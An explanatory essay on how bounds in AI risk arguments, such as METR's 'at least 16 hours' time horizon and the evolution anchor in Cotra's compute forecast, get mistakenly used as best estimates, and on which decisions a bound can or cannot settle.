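# When bounds in AI risk arguments are used as best estimates in decisions

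## Bounds, best estimates and what a decision needs

Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence establish only that some quantity is at least, or at most, a certain size. For example, an argument might establish the minimum number of people a catastrophe would kill, or the maximum computing power needed to build an advanced system. Such a bound does not show how far from it the true figure most likely lies. Decisions about how much to spend on safety, or when to release a model, usually require a best estimate, and people who have only a bound often use it instead. This is sometimes harmless, but it sometimes reverses the decision.

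A case from 2026 shows the step from bound to best estimate. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, rates each model by its 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human's time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. In March, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR gave the result as "at least" 16 hours because only five of its 228 tasks take a person that long or longer, and it warned that measurements in this range were not robust enough for extrapolation.

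A reader commenting on Stefan Schubert's essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) correctly quoted the time horizon as "likely at least 16 hours", but then extrapolated from 16 hours and assumed that the horizon doubles every three months. On those assumptions, the horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours, which is ten times longer, after 3.32 doublings, or about ten months.

The arithmetic is right. The low figure was close to a safe choice for the reader's claim that AI could do month-long tasks in less than a year, since a higher true value only brings the date nearer. But the estimate of "about ten months" depends on the exact starting figure. With the same doubling time, starting from 55 hours gives between four and five months, while starting from 8.5 hours gives nearly thirteen, which would make "less than a year" wrong too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*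 converted the model's jump on a general capability index into a time horizon of 87 hours, from which the wait would be under three months. METR has since added far longer tasks to its suite, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

This mistake has little to do with enthusiasm for AI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that people should calm down about the same graph, but he also wrote that the horizon was "up to sixteen hours", with no "at least". *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents change the economics of software, follows METR's own rule and omits every model above 16 hours from its trend line. This avoids treating a bound as a measurement, but it also discards the information that the newest models have high horizons.

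### Kinds of bound

A lower bound is a value that, according to the argument for it, a quantity does not fall below, and an upper bound is one it does not exceed. A soft bound holds only with some probability, stated or implied, and most bounds in discussions of AI are soft. A point estimate is a single number that stands for an uncertain quantity. It may be the most likely value, or the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, or the expected value, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.

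A bound, a best estimate and an expected value can all come from one forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, her 20th percentile as around 15 and her 80th as around 40. So 15 hours was a soft lower bound, with an 80% chance of holding by her estimate. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve, the three numbers imply an expected value of about 28 hours, which is above the median because the high values stretch further from the middle than the low ones. Someone told only "at least 15 hours" couldn't work out the median or the expected value.

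Some bounds are proved, meaning that they follow by logic or arithmetic from their premises and can be wrong only if a premise is wrong. For example, the risk of cancer from a chemical cannot be less than zero. Similarly, a policy's total benefit is at least the sum of some of its benefits, provided that none of the omitted effects is harmful.

A statistical bound is usually a confidence limit, one end of a range that a procedure would place around the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. That guarantee depends on the statistical model. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), none of the tasks then in use took a person more than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 55 hours for Mythos Preview depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on any task the model attempted. METR also found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons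 of recent models by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would turn 16 hours into about 10.

Some bounds rest on someone's judgement. When METR measured an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces METR's explanation that it had too few long tasks to bound the model's horizon confidently from above. METR added that it would be surprised by a horizon over 20 hours, given its experience with the model and the model's other scores. It therefore had two upper bounds of about 20 hours, and it trusted the judgement rather than the confidence limit. A calculation would need a probability, which this kind of judgement doesn't provide, since "surprised" could mean one chance in five or one in fifty.

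A measurement can also give a bound on only one side. In June 2026, METR ran a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but could not get one from the tasks alone (METR, 2026). From these results and other evidence, it still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

People use the word "conservative" for errors in opposite directions. Cotra called her forecasts "much too conservative" once Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early March, meaning that she had guessed too low. A regulator's conservative estimate of a cancer risk is deliberately high. The Mercatus Center's *Inflated Benefits in Agencies' Economic Analysis* points out that such an estimate overstates the benefits of regulating, so it guards against harm to health but not against wasted money. Because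 "conservative" means deliberately erring in one direction, readers need to know which direction and what decision the estimate is for.

### One cancer risk, three honest numbers

The clearest worked example of what is at stake comes from outside AI. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), were criticising the way American agencies estimated the risks of chemicals. In their example scientists have two sets of assumptions about one chemical. They give a 90% chance to the set that puts the risk of cancer at 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance to the set that puts it at 1 in 10,000, which is 10 in 100,000. The expected value, per 100,000 people, is

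0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

Nobody has made a mistake or hidden anything, and yet the same evidence supports three summaries. To see what hangs on the choice, suppose that a million people are exposed, that every case is fatal, and that the government uses $10 million as its value of a statistical life, the sum it assigns to preventing one expected death on the basis of what people pay for small reductions in risk. (The dollar figures are only for illustration.)

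| Summary of the evidence | Cases per 100,000 | Benefit of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 1 | $100 million |
| Expected value | 1.9 | $190 million |
| Upper bound | 10 | $1,000 million |

If removing the chemical costs $500 million, an official using the upper bound goes ahead, and an official using either of the other numbers does not. If it costs $150 million, only an official using the most likely value declines, and that is the wrong decision because it ignores the one-in-ten chance that the risk is ten times larger. So replacing a misused bound with the most likely value can still lead to the wrong decision.

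The error from using an upper bound as a best estimate depends on the probability of the higher risk, which the bound does not include. If the risk is either 1 or 10, and 10 has probability *p*, the expected value is 1 + 9*p*. That is 1.09 when *p* is 1% and 5.5 when *p* is 50%, but the upper bound is 10 in both cases.

Nichols and Zeckhauser add that expected values will be lower than upper bounds. That is true of bounds that are certain to hold, but a bound that is only very likely to hold can lie below the expected value when the unlikely outcomes are extreme. If there is a 96% chance of 1 death and a 4% chance of 1,000, "at most 1 death" holds with more than 95% probability, but the expected number of deaths is about 41. Cancer regulators seldom face such distributions, but people who estimate the harm from an AI catastrophe routinely do, and for them the usual 95% upper bound may not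 be cautious.

### Why argue from a bound

One reason to offer a bound instead of an estimate is that a bound takes fewer assumptions. An estimate has to account for everything that matters, whereas a lower bound can leave out whatever is hard to measure, as long as each omission makes the figure lower.

Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a case where this worked well. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to tighten the limit on lead in petrol. For children, its analysts counted only harm above the blood-lead levels that the government already defined as potentially dangerous, although many studies suggested damage at lower levels. For heart disease and related deaths in adults they counted only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. Even so, the benefits exceeded the costs by at least three to one. That is a benefit-cost ratio of 3 or more, and any ratio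 above 1 favours acting. Had the analysts added women, other men and less exposed children, the ratio would only have risen. The unfavourable value was enough, so the question of whether to act did not have to wait for a best estimate. (This relies on the cost side being sound; a lower bound on benefits set against an understated cost settles nothing.)

Bounds also help in arguing with people who doubt the premises. Schubert's essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* addresses readers who dismiss human-level AI within a few decades as armchair speculation and want to see clear empirical trends first. He accepts their "epistemically conservative" standard, meaning a reluctance to go beyond solid evidence, but argues that it may no longer favour long timelines. The debate had earlier relied on forecasts of the computing power that advanced AI would need, which offered such readers much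 less of the evidence they wanted. A commenter on the essay objected that the new evidence amounted to AI companies' revenue and the METR graph.

A number chosen so that a sceptic cannot reject it is usually not the writer's own best estimate. A writer who says "at least" normally thinks the true value is higher. A reader who later enters the figure in a spreadsheet as a best estimate has adopted the position of the most sceptical person in the original audience, probably without meaning to.

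In some cases, people argue from a bound because they couldn't get a measurement. METR, for example, would have preferred to measure Mythos Preview but had too few long tasks.

### What a cost-benefit analysis takes in

A cost-benefit analysis compares courses of action by adding up what each would gain and lose. Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that American federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, under guidance from the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the steps in *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, OMB's primer for agencies, the analyst must supply the consequences of each alternative, their size, their value in money where possible, a discount rate for later effects, an account of the effects that are hard to measure, and a description of the uncertainty in the result.

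Expected values suit this procedure because it consists largely of addition. The expected value of a total is the sum of the expected values of its parts, but adding ten separate 95% upper bounds generally does not give a 95% upper bound on the total. Expected values also treat all the options alike, whereas comparing upper bounds can lead someone to choose the riskier option, as Nichols and Zeckhauser show. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone who compares upper bounds would pick A to be safe, but the overall risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A.

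Defenders of upper bounds reply that people are averse to risk and will pay to avoid a bad surprise. Nichols and Zeckhauser agree, but they think caution should affect the value placed on an outcome and leave its probability unchanged. A homeowner may pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a fire with a probability of 1 in 1,000, when the expected loss is only $100. The homeowner has not exaggerated the chance of fire, and pays the extra $100 because of how much the loss would hurt.

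A more serious objection is that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand scattered ones, so society should prefer a certain 10 cancers a year to a 5% chance of 100. Nichols and Zeckhauser are "extremely skeptical" of this, and add that the issue hardly arises for most environmental carcinogens, which cause few and widely scattered cases. That second point does not apply when the feared event is a single catastrophe, as it often is with AI. Their advice about where to put the extra weight still applies, because an analyst can count a catastrophe as worse than the sum of its deaths without inflating its probability.

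A harder, practical problem is that expected values need probabilities, which risk assessors often do not provide. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that EPA officials usually saw only a "plausible upper bound", a practice with a long history in cancer regulation. Decades later, Dudley (2023), commenting on a draft of OMB's revised guidance, was still asking for advice on what to do when risk assessments do not produce the inputs that benefit-cost analysis needs. For some steps, such as extrapolating from animals to humans, Nichols and Zeckhauser conceded that no objective probability existed and could only recommend asking several experts for subjective ones. AI risk analysts also lack objective probabilities for most of the quantities they care about.

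## Which decisions a bound can settle

Some decisions do not need the probabilities that AI risk analysts lack. If every value that a bound allows would lead to the same choice, the bound is enough to settle the decision. Decision theorists describe this situation in terms of dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) reports a consensus that decisions should respect dominance, but adds that it is hard to choose among the options that no other option dominates.

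A bound often settles whether to act, but less often how much to do, which option to prefer, or when to act.

### Whether to act

If a lower bound on an action's benefit is above an upper bound on its cost, the bounds settle whether the action is better than doing nothing. For example, a safety measure that will prevent at least $3 billion of harm and cost at most $2 billion is better than doing nothing, whether the true benefit is $4 billion or $400 billion. Likewise, a measure whose benefit is at most $1 billion and whose cost is at least $2 billion is not worth taking.

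A lower bound below the cost settles nothing. Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and its benefit is at least $1 billion. It is tempting to conclude that the measure fails, because the only benefit figure available is smaller than the cost, but a benefit of $50 billion would fit the same bound. Anyone who wants to reject the measure needs an upper bound on the benefit. That is usually harder to get, since an analyst can no longer leave out whatever is difficult to measure. (Break-even analysis, which asks how large the benefit would have to be, is one way to go on from here.)

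With a soft bound, the answer also depends on what happens when the bound fails. Say a measure costs $100 million and has a 95% chance of bringing at least $150 million in benefits. If it does nothing in the other 5% of cases, its expected benefit is at least 0.95 × 150, or $142.5 million, and it is worth taking. If it instead backfires in those cases and does $2 billion of harm, the expected benefit could be as low as $42.5 million, which is less than the measure costs. The measure is sure to be worth taking on average only if the harm from backfiring is below $850 million.

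The comparison is also only with doing nothing, so the three-to-one ratio for leaded petrol, for example, does not show whether a stricter limit would have been even better.

### How much to do

Suppose that spending *x* billion dollars on safety brings benefits worth 20√*x* billion. The first billion brings 20 billion, and each further billion brings less. The marginal benefit, or the benefit of the last dollar spent, is 10/√*x* dollars. Net benefit is greatest when this has fallen to 1 dollar, at *x* = 100. The benefit is then 200 billion and the net benefit 100 billion.

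Now suppose the planner does not know the coefficient is 20 and uses another number, *k*. The planner will spend *k*²/4. The table shows the results when the true coefficient is 20.

| Coefficient the planner uses | Spending | True benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 20 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 30 | 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 40 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

A planner who halves the coefficient fails to spend 75 billion that would have brought 100 billion, and so loses 25 billion, a quarter of the net benefit. A planner who doubles it spends an extra 300 billion to gain 200 billion, and so loses 100 billion, the entire net benefit. In general, the loss in billions is (*k* − 20)²/4, so it depends on the difference between the two coefficients, not their ratio. A coefficient of 40 is twice as far from 20 as 10 is, so the loss is four times as large. A coefficient of 30 produces the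 same loss as 10.

Low estimates are not generally safer. Suppose instead that a project brings benefits of 1,000 billion if it gets at least 100 billion, and nothing if it gets less, as with a flood barrier that is useless until it is finished. The best spend is still 100, with a net benefit of 900. Someone who spends 25 loses all 25, whereas someone who spends 400 still has a net benefit of 600. Relative to the best spend, the underestimate costs 925 and the overestimate costs 300.

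A lower bound does give some guidance about how much to spend. If the coefficient in the square-root example is at least 10, the planner should spend at least 25 billion. But treating 25 billion as the best amount is the mistake in the first row of the table.

Even this guidance requires a bound on the marginal benefit, and published bounds usually concern the total. At a spend of $225 billion, the total benefit is $300 billion, so the programme as a whole looks worthwhile, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.33. Yet the last billion spent added only about $670 million in benefits. A programme can therefore be more than twice its best size even when there is a sound proof that its benefits exceed its costs.

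### Which option comes first

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. Project A is equally likely to prevent 60 or 140 deaths, and project B is equally likely to prevent 50 or 110.

| | Lower bound | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 60 | 100 |
| Project B | 50 | 80 |

A is ahead on both measures. But if A's team reports its lower bound to be careful, while B's team reports its expected value, the funder compares 60 with 80 and picks B. The grant then saves 20 fewer lives in expectation, and the more careful team goes unfunded.

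Nichols and Zeckhauser describe the same reversal with exaggerated risks. If one substance is actually twice as dangerous as another, but analysts overstate the first risk by a factor of two and the second by a factor of ten, the safer substance will look two and a half times as dangerous as the other. If the analysts had overstated both risks by the same factor, the public would overestimate the danger, but the ranking would still be correct.

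Something similar nearly happened with leaded petrol. Critics of the new limit on lead argued that removing it would put more benzene, a carcinogen, into the air. The benzene estimate was based on studies of workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million, and analysts assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose down to a few parts per billion. Critics were therefore comparing a high estimate for benzene with the EPA's lower bound for lead, and Nichols and Zeckhauser think this might have blocked the rule. It did not, partly because even the inflated estimate came to fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations. Further analysis indicated that the rule would probably reduce benzene overall, because leaded petrol was ruining the catalytic converters that clean exhaust.

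Scoring both options the same way removes this error but does not always rank them. If A prevents between 60 and 140 deaths and B prevents between 50 and 110, and nothing else is known, either could be better. In the case Manski analyses, one option is certain to be better only when its lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

There is an exception when the two options depend on the same unknown. Suppose attackers will make between 10 and 100 attempts on a system, and one safeguard stops half of them while another stops three quarters. The first will stop between 5 and 50 attempts and the second between 7.5 and 75. These ranges overlap a great deal, but the second safeguard stops more attempts, however many there are. Manski's condition applies where any value in one range can occur together with any value in the other.

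When neither option is certain to be better, expected values still rank them, although not everyone accepts that rationality requires following that ranking. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that expected utility has no special status, and that any rule counts as rational if it respects dominance, including stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of success and more likely to reach some. Comparing one project's lower bound with another's expected value fails even this permissive standard, because it picks project B although project A stochastically dominates it.

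### When to act

One hypothetical forecast is that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will "probably" arrive by 2060, where "probably" means a chance of at least 50%. A government is choosing between a five-year plan of emergency measures and a thirty-year plan to train researchers and build institutions, each costing 4 units. The five-year plan is worth 100 units if the AI arrives by the end of 2031 and 20 if it arrives between then and 2060. The thirty-year plan is worth 10 in the early case and 100 in the later one. Neither plan is worth anything if the AI arrives after 2060.

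The forecast is enough to justify preparing, because the expected value of either plan exceeds the cost even in the worst case. The five-year plan's expected value is lowest, at 10, when all the probability falls in the later period. The thirty-year plan's is lowest, at 5, when all the probability falls in the early period.

A forecast that the AI will probably arrive by 2060 is not enough to choose between the five-year plan and the thirty-year plan. If the chance of arrival is 40% by the end of 2031 and 10% between then and 2060, the five-year plan is worth 42 and the thirty-year plan 14. If the two chances are swapped, the values are 18 and 41. Both cases fit the forecast. The five-year plan is better only if more than about 47% of the probability of arrival by 2060 falls in the first five years, and the forecast doesn't give that share.

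A real argument about AI has the same structure. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks whether launching superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

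(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. Within the model, then, someone who is confident that the risk is under 97% has enough information to prefer launching now to never launching. But that person can't tell from the threshold whether to launch now or in ten years.

Bostrom treats the launch date separately. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, while people go on dying of other causes. In a simple version of this model, people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year before the launch and 1 in 1,400 a year after it, and safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting then raises life expectancy until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the two death rates and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. The table gives the results for a risk that starts at 50%.

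| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | about 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | about 4 years |

Bostrom observes that both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an earlier launch, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow and achieves its purpose quickly when it is fast. A lower bound on safety progress is therefore not reliably cautious, since a planner who uses it as an estimate may launch too early or too late. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the planner uses a lower bound of 1%, the launch comes nine years too early. If the risk falls by 50% a year and the planner uses a lower bound of 10%, the launch comes about five years too late.

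### The direction of caution

Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative. It ignores more radical possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers, and leaves out the accidents and infections that superintelligence might also prevent. These omissions understate what a successful launch could bring, which is the right way to err for someone arguing in favour of launching. But the figure also assumes that medicine will largely defeat ageing, so a safety regulator would probably regard it as bold. If success added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, the same formula would put the highest acceptable risk at one in three.

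Drug approval shows what happens when an agency is cautious about only one kind of error. Suppose that a drug would save 100 lives a year and that its side effects would kill 30 people a year in expectation, with an upper bound of 120. An official who uses the upper bound rejects the drug and gives up an expected 70 lives a year, though the decision looks prudent to anyone who counts only the deaths the drug might cause. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration puts too much weight on the harm from drugs it approves and too little on the harm from drugs it withholds, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

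In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong form of the principle, which requires regulating an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. He argues that regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle would forbid every available choice. His objection applies to caution that considers only whether a risk exists. It doesn't rule out judging one risk to be much worse than the other and favoring the choice that avoids it.

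Much of the disagreement about AI concerns which risk is worse. Someone who fears a catastrophe will want to use high estimates of the danger. But if delay also leads to deaths, using high estimates is incautious about those deaths. Bostrom puts the number of people who die each day at 170,000. His calculation counts only people now alive. He notes that his earlier work, which took future generations into account, found that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction. So whether it is more prudent to overestimate or underestimate the danger depends on whose interests count, and evidence about the technology cannot settle that.

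A calculation made for one of these purposes can easily be used for another. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's forum version expected people to cite its narrow calculation to support a vague sense that faster is better. The reply was that the paper examines one moral viewpoint, which might form part of a wider view, and does not recommend that viewpoint as a whole.

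### When one kind of error costs more

Statisticians have a precise account of how far to lean in one direction. It starts from a loss function, a rule that gives the cost of each possible error. Suppose that someone must plan around a single number, and that each unit by which it falls short of the truth costs *a*, while each unit by which it exceeds the truth costs *b*. Start from a low number and raise it a little at a time. Each small increase saves *a* if the truth lies above the number and costs *b* if the truth lies below it. If *F* is the probability that the truth lies below, raising the number pays as long as *a*(1 − *F*) is greater than *bF*. The best number is the one at which

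*F* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If underestimating does nine times as much harm as overestimating, *F* is 9/10, and the best single number is the 90th percentile, which the truth has a 90% chance of falling below. If overestimating does nine times as much harm, the best number is the 10th percentile, and if both do equal harm, it is the median. Christoffersen and Diebold derive this rule in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997) and stress that the best forecast is deliberately biased when the harms are unequal. Gneiting traces the result to 1960s books on statistical decision theory in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009).

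The expected value is the best number to use when the loss grows with the square of the error, as in the square-root spending example, where the loss was (*k* − 20)²/4. A planner who is unsure of the coefficient in that example should use its expected value, even though using double the true coefficient causes a larger loss than using half of it.

The percentile rule also answers some questions about how much to do. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) considers someone who buys protection against a loss of uncertain size. If each unit of protection costs $1 and each unit of unprotected loss costs $10, buying a unit too many wastes $1, while buying a unit too few costs a net $9, after subtracting the $1 saved. Because buying too little is nine times as expensive per unit, the buyer should protect up to the 90th percentile of the possible loss. Electricity grid operators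 face this kind of problem when they decide how much reserve power to hold against changes in wind and sunshine.

A soft bound is the best number to plan with for someone who loses more from errors in one direction than in the other. In Cotra's time-horizon forecast, the 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40. A security team for which underestimating the models is four times as harmful as overestimating them should plan for 40 hours. A company that would lose four times as much by overestimating the models, perhaps because it has promised customers work that the models may not be able to do, should plan for 15. The two can agree about AI, yet each would do badly with the other's number.

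If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, we can calculate the average loss. The table shows this loss when an error in one direction does nine times as much harm as an equal error in the other. The loss is measured in units of the smaller harm per unit of error times the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the possible values are).

| Number used | Loss if underestimating costs more | Loss if overestimating costs more |
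|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 12.0 | 1.8 |
| Median | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90th percentile | 1.8 | 12.0 |

An estimate deliberately set high or low to suit a particular decision cuts the loss by more than half compared with using the median. Using the same estimate for a decision where errors in the other direction do more harm makes the loss three times as large as using the median would.

A shaded number can also go out of date, because the right amount of shading depends on how uncertain the quantity is. Christoffersen and Diebold show that a fixed safety margin can do worse than no margin when uncertainty is unusually low. If one error is nine times as bad as the other and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this happens once the standard deviation drops below about a third of the level for which the margin was chosen. A margin that made sense when little was known about AI systems could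 therefore become harmful as measurements improve, even if the consequences of the two errors stay the same.

Readers often can't tell whether a forecaster has deliberately raised or lowered a number. Gneiting quotes earlier researchers who noted that people sometimes take a forecast to be an expected value, although nobody asked the forecaster for one. To show how much this matters, he simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the price was generated and always gave its true expected value. A second always said 5, and a third always said 0.05. By squared error, the informed forecaster did much better than the other two. By average absolute error, the forecaster who always said 0.05 did slightly better than the informed one, with 0.96 against 0.97. When Gneiting measured each error as a share of the forecast, the forecaster who always said 5 did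 best.

These results follow from the scoring, though they look absurd. The price was usually low and occasionally very high, so its median was less than half its expected value, and a forecaster judged by absolute error should have forecast the median. For this reason, *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) reserves the word "forecast" for the whole range of possible values with their probabilities, and treats any single number taken from it as a decision to be justified by the consequences of being wrong.

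## Compute anchors and the forecast of when advanced AI would arrive

In the early 2020s, the best-known probability distribution for when transformative AI would arrive came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety. Her *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) compared the computing power needed to train a transformative system with the amount somebody could afford. The amount needed falls as algorithms improve, the affordable amount rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow, and the forecast date is the year the two meet. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

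### Six guesses at the computing power needed

Nobody in 2020 knew how much computation a transformative system would take, so Cotra estimated it using biological comparisons, which she called anchors. Computation is measured here in FLOP, or floating-point operations. For scale, the largest training run of 2019, which produced DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this was far too low because AI systems need much more experience than people do. AlphaStar, for example, played for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She therefore raised the median by a factor of a thousand, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

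Three more anchors assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain, trained in roughly the way that engineers train networks today. The formula is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α,

where *F* is the computation the model does per second of experience, *P* is its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and *K* and α, which is about 0.8, describe how the need for data grows with size. Cotra put *F* at about 10¹⁶ and *P* at about 3 × 10¹⁴. *H* is the horizon, the amount of experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, but one that runs a company might wait years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short (typically half a minute), medium (about nine hours) and long (about a year).

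The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. Cotra doubted this anchor because a mouse genome is about the same size as a human one. By this reasoning, a few million dollars should have been enough to train a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person, but no such model existed.

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by an average population of 10²¹ animals and 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The per-animal figure is roughly the computation of a nematode worm.

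She then ruled out amounts of compute smaller than AlphaStar's and lowered the probability of anything below 10²⁷, reasoning that if so little were enough, some company would already have built advanced AI. This raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
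| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

Some later accounts give different numbers from the report. Alexander's 2022 essay gives 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ for the three neural network anchors. His follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 10⁴⁵ for evolution, ten thousand times the report's figure.

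### From computing power to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Alexander lists the trends that Cotra expected to close the gap. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, faster than its recent pace. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

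Forecasters combine these trends into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's figures imply that effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32) from 2025 onwards.

Each anchor had a wide spread around its median, but each trend was a single number. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the distribution of computing needs covers more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that Cotra spent most of her time on this distribution and relatively little on the trends.

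### A ceiling inside an average

The forecast uses the evolution anchor in two ways, first as a soft upper bound. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. Machines could already recognise objects after far less computation than evolution had needed, and AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution did in a second. Engineers could also use smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness than nature did.

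The same number also serves as one of the estimates, with a 10% chance of being about right. An amount that is probably more than enough could still turn out to be the amount required, so the number can fill both roles. But Cotra believed that engineers could improve on evolution, which argued for a lower median. She kept 10⁴¹ partly as "an easy fudge" for things she had left out, such as the evolution of cells before neurons, so its position was not purely an estimate. She also described the long-horizon anchor as a default that "errs conservative", meaning that it probably overstates the computation required. If the requirement was larger than every anchor, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

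These choices affected the median much less than they would have affected an expected value. The anchors below the medium-horizon network have a combined weight of 35%, as do the anchors above it plus the "more than any of these" row. The median therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and it would stay there if the evolution anchor were 10⁴⁵ instead of 10⁴¹. In an expected value, a 10% chance of 10⁴¹ would contribute 10⁴⁰, far more than all the lower anchors combined.

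The weight on the ceiling does affect the median date, though. Suppose someone used the last two rows of the table, evolution and "more than any of these", only as limits, and divided all the probability among the five anchors that require less compute, in proportion to their weights. The median would then be the year by which those five had accumulated 40 of their 80 percentage points. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives Cotra's best guess for 2036 as 18%. If the probability rises steadily from there to 50% in 2052, it passes 40% in 2047. So including the last two rows in the average delayed the median by about five years, assuming that the evolution anchor adds almost nothing before mid-century.

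Critics have also questioned whether the upper bound is high enough. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that animals evolved in an environment, so anyone repeating the process would have to simulate that environment as well as the neurons. He did not know how large the omission was, but thought it might be many orders of magnitude. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses the energy that animals consume to calculate an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰, a fifth of Cotra's figure. That calculation covers only the animals, so it doesn't address Sempere's objection.

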